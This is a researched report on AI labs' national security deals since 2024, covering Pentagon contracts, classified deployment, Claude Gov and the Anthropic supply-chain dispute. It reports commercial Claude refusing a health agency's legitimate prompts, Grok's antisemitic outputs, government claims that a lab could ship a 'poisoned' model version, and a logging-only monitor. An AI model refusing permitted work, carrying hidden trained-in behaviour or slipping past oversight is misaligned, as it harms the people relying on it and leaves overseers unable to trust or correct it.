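# National security partnerships between frontier AI labs and governments since 2024

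## How a frontier AI model reaches a security agency

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. The best known in the United States are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Their main products are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can summarise documents, write software or analyse data. At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had rules that barred or narrowly limited military use. By 2026 all three had supplied the US military, and some of their models ran on classified networks. Most public information concerns one customer, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. China, Britain, France and Israel have their own arrangements.

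### From prohibition to "any lawful use"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy, its rules for what customers may do with its models, prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI removed the second phrase that week without announcing it, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new policy still mentioned weapons as an example under a general rule against harming people. A company spokesman said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, and cited cybersecurity tools planned with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer whom the reporters consulted, thought the new wording replaced a plain prohibition with a requirement to comply with the law. Later events support her reading, since the Pentagon went on to press all its suppliers to accept legality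 as the standard.

Anthropic instead kept its general rules and wrote exceptions to them. In June 2024 it announced contract terms that let selected government agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to get early warning of military activity. Its restrictions on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stayed in force. The help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists what Anthropic weighs before it loosens a rule, including the degree of "independent and democratic oversight" over the agency. A private company was therefore judging whether each agency had enough oversight.

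Meta followed in November 2024. Its Llama models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024) that ChatGPT and Claude are not open-weight. Nick Clegg confirmed in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that Meta was making Llama available to American defence and security agencies and their contractors. Scale AI, one of the partners he named, was already training Llama further to help plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities.

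On 4 February 2025, Google deleted a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) described the passage from screenshots. Google had made the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project to improve how weapons systems identify targets. It ruled out weapons designed to hurt people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, according to an AFP report in Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google's *Responsible AI* post now says instead that the company will respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and will itself assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh" the risks.

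The Pentagon began to set its own terms after signing prototype contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo, one of three memos that day (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). It gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In practice, Defense One (2026) explained, a use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

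In the same memo, Hegseth called for the newest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, and for leading models to be available to three million staff at all classification levels. He set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. He also wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. In letters to suppliers published by Senator Warner's office (2026), six Democratic senators complained that the strategy was "conspicuously silent" on governance. Their complaint is fair, at least about the unclassified text, in which Hegseth asked for measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact but not of legal review.

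### From the lab to the analyst

A contract is the first step in getting an OpenAI model to an intelligence analyst at a combatant command, one of the headquarters that run American military operations. OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on classified use on 27 February 2026, and the company published parts of the text the next day. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) could not use the model under this agreement, because OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) excludes the department's intelligence agencies unless they sign a new one.

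To run on a classified network, the model next needs machines that the government has cleared for secrets, and a lab without such machines has to go through a cloud company that has them. When OpenAI signed its Defense Department deal, its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Anthropic had dealt with the same problem in November 2024 by partnering with Amazon Web Services and the data-analysis company Palantir. Open's *The Claude War* describes that partnership as the step that preceded Claude's deployment in classified settings.

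The model then needs security accreditation. The Pentagon grades cloud networks by "impact level" (IL). According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, IL5 networks can hold sensitive but unclassified data, IL6 covers information up to secret, and IL7 covers more highly restricted material. An official must also grant an authorization to operate, which formally accepts the risk of running that system on that network. Hegseth's memo told offices to accept one another's authorizations quickly, so that an approved model doesn't have to repeat the process at every command. Even so, a model may come into use long after the contract is signed. When the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI and other companies for IL6 and IL7 in May 2026, Federal News Network reported that it was unclear when the models would be available there.

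The analyst then uses the model through an application, which passes on requests and may connect the model to documents and other tools. The Pentagon's department-wide application is GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini at IL5. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), said that the office planned to add models and extend the portal to IL6 and IL7. He said the users included civilians and contractors as well as soldiers, "anybody with a [Common Access Card]", the department's standard identity card. A user may therefore well be a logistics clerk or a consultant.

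### What the supplier can still see

A lab can monitor how customers use a model on its ordinary commercial service. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a safeguards team checks for violations and may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user. This doesn't work on a classified network, because the analyst's questions and the model's answers may be secret and so can't be sent to a company whose staff mostly lack clearance.

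How much a lab can see and control after its model is deployed depends on who runs the system. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot see or technically control its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that it has no "kill switch", Axios reported in *Anthropic: No “kill switch” for AI in classified settings* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the Pentagon was accusing it of meddling in military operations, but by August 2026 the government no longer disputed that the company lacked such access. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

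OpenAI claims to have kept more control. It says that it deploys only in the cloud, runs its own controls there and involves engineers and researchers with security clearances, which lets it "independently verify" that its limits hold. This is the company's own account, and the verification depends on a small number of cleared employees. The senators asked whether those employees can tell their uncleared bosses about misuse.

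Instead of using the cloud, an agency can run a copy of the model on a device in the field, such as a drone or a vehicle, which engineers call edge deployment. The device may have to work without a connection, in which case the supplier can't observe the model or update anything around it. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only rule also keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on board. This is true of a model that steers the weapon, but the rule doesn't stop a model in a data centre from proposing targets to the people who fire. For a supplier of open-weight models, the distinction between cloud and edge deployment hardly matters. Clegg mentioned that IBM was bringing Llama to data centres that security agencies manage themselves, where Meta need not be involved at all.

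### Where a limit can sit

Four things can stop an analyst from using the model for a given purpose: law and agency policy, the contract, the refusals the lab trained into the model, and the safety stack (technical controls such as classifiers that flag or block requests). Who can change each of these after the contract is signed matters more than how strict it looks at signing.

Agency policy is easier to change than law, which only Congress can amend. The Pentagon can revise its directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, on its own. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Joe Biden's memorandum of October 2024. Statutes also leave gaps. Anthropic's example was that the government may buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant;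 an AI system could extract far more information from such records than a room of analysts could.

A contract binds both sides until they agree to amend it, but an "all lawful uses" clause removes much of that protection because the permitted uses then depend on law and policy, and the customer writes part of the policy. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract's limits. The company also says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, though it would first have to learn of the breach. The government can end contracts too. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to terminate, as far as the law allows, contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with waivers of at most a year.

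Refusals are trained into the model, so a model that declines a request will also decline it on a sealed network where nobody from the lab is watching. The lab normally decides how to retrain a closed model, so a customer who wants fewer refusals has to ask. Papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit include a Pentagon request that OpenAI minimise refusals; both parties said that these were drafts and that the final contract has no such provision. Labs do make special versions for customers like the Pentagon, and Amodei (2026), in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, claimed that Anthropic was the first to do so. Refusals are limited as a safeguard because outsiders cannot easily tell what training has put into a model. Government lawyers told a court in July 2026 that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon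 cannot evaluate them like hardware, Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon can test a model before deployment, but only on the requests that testers think to try.

Whoever operates the safety stack controls it. Under OpenAI's February agreement that is OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" and can update its classifiers as it sees fit. But NSPM-11, issued three months later, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum's text doesn't settle whether a classifier that blocks a request counts as preventing use. On a broad reading, the supplier would lose the one limit it can adjust after delivery, and agencies could veto changes to it.

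### Two questions for every case

The first question about any such channel is whether it concentrates capability by giving executive and security agencies better AI than courts, legislatures, companies or the public have. That depends on how capable the agency's version is compared with the one on general sale, how early the agency gets it, how few others have it, and how freely the agency may use it. Official American documents from 2026 suggest that the agencies thought they were behind on timing. Hegseth's target was 30 days after public release, and Trump's memorandum refers to "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce. Access to unreleased models would put the agencies ahead of the public. But an agency can also gain an advantage from an ordinary model if it may use the model in ways the supplier forbids to everyone else.

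The other question concerns independent oversight, meaning the power of a body outside both the agency and the supplier to learn how a model is used and to stop misuse. These two abilities need to be considered separately, because a legislator may learn of a misuse but have no quick way to end it, and a judge who could end it may never hear of it. An agency's responsibility for its own conduct does not count as independent oversight. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use and explicitly forbids unlawful surveillance, but Small Wars Journal found no dedicated oversight mechanism for these commitments. A supplier's monitoring counts only if the supplier can pass what it learns to someone else. In March 2026, the senators asked the companies when they would tell Congress about unlawful use of their models and whether any contract limited their freedom to do so.

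## The four Pentagon prototype contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon had already listed OpenAI's award a month earlier, in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC, but not xAI. Because CDAO named xAI as a recipient on the same day, xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase.

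The Pentagon described all four projects in nearly the same words, saying each company would "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "warfighting and enterprise domains", meaning combat and the department's office work. CDAO said the companies would build agentic workflows, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. The Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support, as Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Jim Kelly, Google's vice president for federal sales, was more specific about its products, listing AI agents, chips for training models, and access to Google's American computing infrastructure, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*.

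The choice of xAI was contentious. An update had recently caused its chatbot Grok to make racist and antisemitic comments, including one in which it called itself "MechaHitler", Albon reported. The company's owner, Elon Musk, had also spent months in the White House cutting federal spending. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon about the offensive posts, xAI's access to sensitive government data and the possibility that Musk was profiting improperly from his time in government (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”*, 2025).

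### What the Pentagon has committed

A contract's ceiling is the most it can pay out. At signing, the Pentagon obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998 to each company, or one per cent of the $200 million ceiling, for a total of just under $8 million. Press reports often confused the two figures. According to Infobae, the newsletter AI Weekly reported that the Pentagon had awarded $600 million of work to Anthropic, Google and xAI, when it had committed about $6 million. Google's announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), identifies the figure as a ceiling in the text but not in the headline.

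The Pentagon later extended OpenAI's agreement by a year and added one dollar, bringing the total commitment to $1,999,999, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, last updated on 31 March 2026. OpenAI had signed its amendment for classified networks a month before that update, so either the Pentagon had not yet committed money for the classified work or it had recorded the money elsewhere. For Anthropic and AIQ Phase, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590015* list only the original sum, but both records date from August 2025 and would not include later changes. All these figures are commitments, and the records don't show how much the companies have received.

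U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, gave OpenAI a $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training", Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. That is about 75 per cent more than the Pentagon had committed under the frontier AI agreement.

The published end dates also differ. The Pentagon's notices listed July 2026 as the expected completion date for all four projects. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that this was short for OpenAI's contract, since many large Pentagon technology contracts spread their headline value over several years, sometimes a decade. However, Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, and the procurement records for Anthropic and AIQ Phase run to July 2027. OpenAI's record originally listed an end date of June 2026 and now lists June 2027.

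### How an other transaction agreement works

All four contracts are other transaction agreements, which the law defines as agreements other than ordinary contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Many federal procurement rules therefore don't apply to them. Section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, authorizes the Pentagon to use them for prototypes. Congress defined prototypes to include any "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", which easily covers a language model adapted to military planning.

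The Pentagon can use this form if a "nontraditional defense contractor" or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part in the project. It can also use it if all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors, if non-federal money covers at least a third of the cost, or if a senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify it. HigherGov's records for OpenAI, Anthropic and AIQ Phase cite nontraditional participation and show no outside funding. Nontraditional contractors can be large, and the same records class all three as large businesses.

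The expected cost of a prototype agreement determines who must approve it and whether the Pentagon must notify Congress beforehand. Between $100 million and $500 million, including all options, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that the project qualifies and that this form of agreement is essential to its success. The U.S. Code does not require anyone to send that statement to Congress. Above $500 million, a more senior official must find the form essential to critical national security objectives, and the Pentagon must give the congressional defence committees at least 30 days' written notice. Each lab's ceiling was far below $500 million. The four total $800 million, but the law counts each transaction separately, so the Pentagon could start a programme of that potential size without telling Congress first.

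The Pentagon may spend up to $500 million on one such agreement without notifying Congress, according to Infobae's summary of a Wired investigation, but this applies only to prototypes. If the Pentagon uses the same authority to award a successful company a production contract worth more than $100 million, it must notify the defence committees at the time of the award, rather than 30 days before.

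Competition rules are also looser, though the Pentagon must still use competitive procedures for prototypes "to the maximum extent practicable". HigherGov lists the agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and AIQ Phase as competed but gives the number of bidders as "not applicable", so an outsider can't tell whom they beat. The larger exemption is for production contracts. If the Pentagon chose a company competitively and the company completed its prototype successfully, the Pentagon may award it the production contract without another competition, even if the original call for proposals didn't mention production. A $2 million prototype can therefore be worth much more to a lab than its price, because it may lead to a production contract that rivals can't bid on.

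An agreement that provides for payments above $5 million must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's Government Accountability Office, examine the company's records for up to three years after the final payment. The rule doesn't apply to a company that made no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, so the companies most likely to be exempt are newcomers to government work, the kind of supplier this form of agreement is meant to attract. The contracting office can also waive the audit clause if it tells Congress and the Comptroller General why before signing.

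The agreements have become harder for the public to find. They don't appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main spending website, because they fall outside the ordinary procurement regulations, Poulson explained. Another federal database used to be the main place to look them up, but in late February 2026 the government began redirecting its visitors to a new site, which requires an account to view the records.

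### Tradewinds

CDAO has a fast route to such agreements, called Tradewinds. Its central part is an online marketplace of pitch videos that opened in November 2022, according to the Department of War's *Tradewinds* page. A company uploads a video of at most five minutes explaining how its product serves one of the Pentagon's current priorities. Reviewers assess new videos at least once a month and put the successful ones on a site that only people with a government or military email address can open. Officials across the department can then buy the products shown there, and have sometimes awarded contracts in under a week, a defence official told Wired.

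Products on the site have "post-competition" status. Tradewinds' *Your Marketplace for AI/ML, Digital and Data Analytics Solutions* claims that the site's vetting satisfies the competition requirements for both ordinary procurement and other transaction agreements. Legally, then, the competition took place when the reviewers judged the video, possibly long before a particular office decided what it needed. CDAO invites products that meet existing requirements, close capability gaps or offer new technical advances, which is broad enough to include almost any AI model.

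Tradewinds (2024) reports that 32 organisations made $200 million in awards through the marketplace in fiscal year 2024, with an average lead time of 51 days. Suppliers had submitted 967 products by September 2024, and 395 were available to buy. Total awards had passed $3.26 billion by February 2026, according to AI Weekly's figures in Infobae. Late in the Biden administration, the Pentagon was asking for products that promoted a culture of responsible AI, but in 2026 it asked for technology to increase the lethality of its forces and for AI agents to help select targets.

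OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take part in Tradewinds, but none has confirmed winning its 2025 contract that way. CDAO said only that it had used its "organic acquisition authority", meaning its own power to make awards.

### What the released papers contain

The terms of the four contracts became public only in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, covering the original agreements and later amendments.

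The reporters had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the pages they received is marked as a draft. But the government has since disowned the document that asks OpenAI for fewer refusals. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. Other pages could turn out to be drafts too, although the articles report no dispute over the terms that all four contracts share.

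The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. Under a section on information sharing, each lab also gives the Pentagon access to its best models, comments on the department's plans for adopting AI, and briefs officials on model performance, likely applications and future trends. Google's agreement includes seminars on responsible AI and briefings, in classified and unclassified settings, on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or operation.

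The Pentagon can give the labs sensitive information in return. The contracts mention datasets for testing models on military tasks, the department's plans for AI, and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". That last phrase allows the Pentagon's view of a threat to influence what a lab builds and when it releases it, including for civilian customers. A lab's projections could also alert the Pentagon to a new capability before Congress or the public knows about it. Knowing about a capability is still less than having access to it, and it is unclear from the terms quoted by The Intercept whether a lab's "best" models include unreleased ones.

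Each lab must also provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting what could go wrong with future models or how people might misuse them. In the contracts, the Pentagon credits the labs with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and says their help would let it "avoid strategic surprise".

The released papers show what the Pentagon first asked of the labs. Later versions of the contracts add deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. During negotiations over these amendments, Anthropic refused to sign terms for classified networks.

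### Who tests the models, and who advises on strategy

The Pentagon has published little about how it tests what it buys. Neither its award notices nor CDAO's announcement mentions a test that the models had to pass. The document that the government later disowned lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. The Intercept found the same heading in the signed amendment of February 2026, with all the text under it redacted. OpenAI evidently has some part in testing its own models, but it is not public whether anyone independent repeats the tests. This matters because a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without competition. The Pentagon may well judge success on its own evidence, but if it relies mainly on the supplier's tests, the company with the most to gain is evaluating itself.

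Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, has the same objection to the risk forecasts. She told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts have had little evidence behind them and have favoured risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She thinks relying on these forecasts is a conflict of interest and lets companies settle life-and-death questions that belong to democratic institutions. She wants independent assessors to do the forecasting.

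Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, was struck mainly by how closely the labs and the military work together. She also argued that the contracts cast doubt on the limits Anthropic and OpenAI say they have set on autonomous weapons, because both companies had already agreed to work on "autonomous systems". That wording is weak evidence, because the term also covers systems such as supply vehicles, and a lab could work on a weapon without letting a machine decide to kill. Her point about closeness is better supported, since the contracts commit the companies to advising the department as well as supplying it.

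The Pentagon wants that advice because the labs know things it doesn't. CDAO said the awards would bring in "the best U.S.-based frontier AI talent" to help apply the technology to the department's problems. The labs' knowledge is a good reason to ask them for forecasts, because the people training the next model are likely to know more than anyone else about what it will be able to do. The Pentagon could still use that knowledge and meet Khlaaf's objection by having someone else check what the labs say, but the contract terms reported so far don't provide for such a check.

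The argument from expertise is weaker for strategy. Under its agreement, Google will "inform DOD and CDAO strategy" on AI, and all four labs give feedback on adoption plans so that the technology can be "delivered and scaled". The Pentagon is asking them how the military should adopt more AI, which assumes that it should. Having four rival suppliers helps the Pentagon compare their claims about whose model is better, but it helps much less with deciding how much AI to buy, because all four gain if the Pentagon buys more.

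## Claude Gov, a model made for classified work

Claude Gov is the best documented example of a government-specific model, a commercial model that a lab has changed for official work. Anthropic built it for American defence and intelligence agencies. Much of what the public knows about it comes from two lawsuits. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to accept "all lawful uses", and both sides then had to explain to judges how the model runs on military networks.

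### How Claude reached classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. That November, Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer the model to these agencies, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The partners ran the platforms and Anthropic supplied the model. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov through such platforms in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic announced Claude Gov publicly three months later.

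Anthropic wrote in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already had the models, and that only people working in classified environments could use them. In Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), an unnamed person familiar with the product said the models could run on top secret systems. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. This is consistent with that person's claim but doesn't prove it, because the clearance concerns the company's work on secret projects, not where its models run.

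Claude's June 2025 authorizations went no higher than IL5, which excludes classified data. Anthropic reached classified systems through its partners, as it explained in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, announced a deal to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches. The deal nominally gave Congress and the courts the same model as the security agencies, but without the secret data or military software used with it. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump told agencies to stop using them.

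### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic listed four improvements over the commercial model. Claude Gov refuses less often when a user gives it classified material, and it better understands intelligence and defence documents. It is also more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and better at interpreting cybersecurity data. Anthropic's announcement gave no test results and didn't say which commercial model it started from, so outsiders can't tell how large the gains are.

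The change in refusals probably matters most to users. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the commercial Claude may decline to work with classified material because of its ordinary guardrails. This is sensible on the open internet, where someone who pastes in a secret document may well have no right to it, but it would make the model useless for much of an intelligence agency's work. Anthropic therefore trained Claude Gov to accept more requests, including some about military operations and threat analysis that the commercial model would turn down.

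The commercial version's safeguards can sometimes intervene in real time, but Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives prompts a risk score and records it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the monitor can't block anything or affect the model's behaviour, and that Anthropic can't read the scores.

Whoever holds those risk scores has a log of which requests looked dangerous. An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could ask for the log, and checking it for misuse would be more practical than reading every prompt. But the scores reflect what the monitor's designers thought was risky, so a surveillance request phrased as routine data analysis might score low.

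### The limits on use

Anthropic says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. For the Pentagon, it added a government-specific addendum that allows foreign intelligence analysis, which Anthropic first permitted in June 2024. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of the policy also permitted offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The 2024 exceptions did not cover these uses, so Anthropic seems to have loosened the terms as its government business grew.

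Prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare applied throughout. In its complaint, Anthropic described the second as lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". On that reading, an officer could ask Claude for likely targets as long as a person decided whether to strike.

The companies that ran the platforms agreed to this policy, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. If a military unit broke the rules, Anthropic could have learned of it only from a partner or the Pentagon. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed an operation. Since his company couldn't see how the military used Claude, he can only have meant that no customer had complained. The Pentagon did not object until autumn 2025, when the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil.

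### Who controls the model after delivery

Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a declaration that the company can't see or control the model after that, and the government submitted nothing to rebut this.

A deployed model does not learn from use or change by itself. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so to update Claude it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then run security tests and their own evaluations, in which they give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. The new model goes into operation only if it is approved. Anthropic responds to feedback but neither runs nor supervises the evaluation. It remains an open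 question whether suppliers evaluate their own prototypes under the July 2025 contracts.

The government changed its account of the danger during the lawsuit. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, declared on 17 March 2026 that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version and that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

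Michael also pointed out that some Anthropic engineers hold security clearances and may work on a deployed model. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon can give them access, and that they then work for the Pentagon under its supervision. These engineers are probably the people at Anthropic most likely to come across a misuse of Claude. It is doubtful that they could tell anyone, because the details would be secret and the Pentagon could withdraw their access.

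On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic, although the California court had struck down the other in August. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). By the time of the ruling the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

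The argument about training is stronger than the one about updates, because tests can miss what a lab has trained into a model. The updates argument is hard to reconcile with the undisputed evidence in California that the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it.

### The refusals the government complained about

In the best documented case, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly, but the California judge saw no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

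The D.C. Circuit gave such complaints more weight. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, presumably the CDC, and that Anthropic had said a potential Pentagon operation would violate its terms of use. The second complaint was about the contract, not a model's refusal.

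The CDC's experience is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had trained specifically to refuse less. The Pentagon's underlying argument, that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, is more serious. Because a deployed model is static, Anthropic cannot interfere with it during an operation, but nobody can retrain it on the spot to fix a refusal either.

### What the military used Claude for

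Anthropic has described Claude's uses only in broad terms. In his February statement, Amodei listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among them. The company's complaint adds software for offensive and defensive cyber operations, document review, and help for officials who must decide quickly. Three D.C. Circuit judges wrote in an April 2026 order that the Pentagon had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", but the passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) doesn't name the operations.

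Claude's use in one specific system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, is confirmed on the record. Commanders use this software to bring battlefield data together and select targets. Michael told reporters on 10 September 2026 that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He didn't explain what Claude did in Maven, and it would matter a great deal whether it summarised reports or ranked targets.

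Claims about particular operations have less support. In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* lists Claude as a tool that special forces used in the raid, without naming a source. West Side Story's *Anthropic labeled a national security risk by Department of Defense over safeguards* gives more detail, crediting the Wall Street Journal with reporting that Claude sorted through Palantir's data to find targets to bomb. By that account, Anthropic then asked Palantir exactly how the military had used the model.

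The court record describes a similar episode, in which Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The operation may well have been the Venezuela raid and the company Palantir, but the judge named neither. She noted that the record didn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to it.

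The evidence for Iran is even thinner. The American Bazaar wrote that Claude was "reportedly used" in the American strikes there but gave no source. Claude stayed in service on classified systems for months after the ban, so it could have been used, but that doesn't show it had a part in any particular strike. Amodei said he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a role in the strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren. That is consistent with the company's lack of access, which leaves it unable to confirm or deny such reports from its own records.

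Even if the Venezuela report is accurate, the military probably complied with Anthropic's terms. Sorting data for people who then choose the targets is not autonomous warfare as Anthropic defined it, and Michael said the terms clearly permitted the use the executive had questioned. The two prohibitions would have covered very little of an ordinary military operation.

### Moving to other models

When Trump banned Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026, he gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing its services during that time. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all parts of the department to remove the company's products from every system and network within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contractors. Some contractors had to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's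 products, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's 180-day period ended at the start of September. On 10 September, Michael estimated about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved, and said the rest was on track to follow by the end of the month. Mondaq also gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities, so the department either extended its original schedule or missed it.

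Michael's figure is an official's estimate, and he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. Completion by October was also only his forecast. The delay may not have been entirely technical, since from late March an injunction in California blocked part of the government's action against Anthropic. According to news reports in April, the NSA, a Pentagon agency, was starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, despite the Pentagon's separation from the company.

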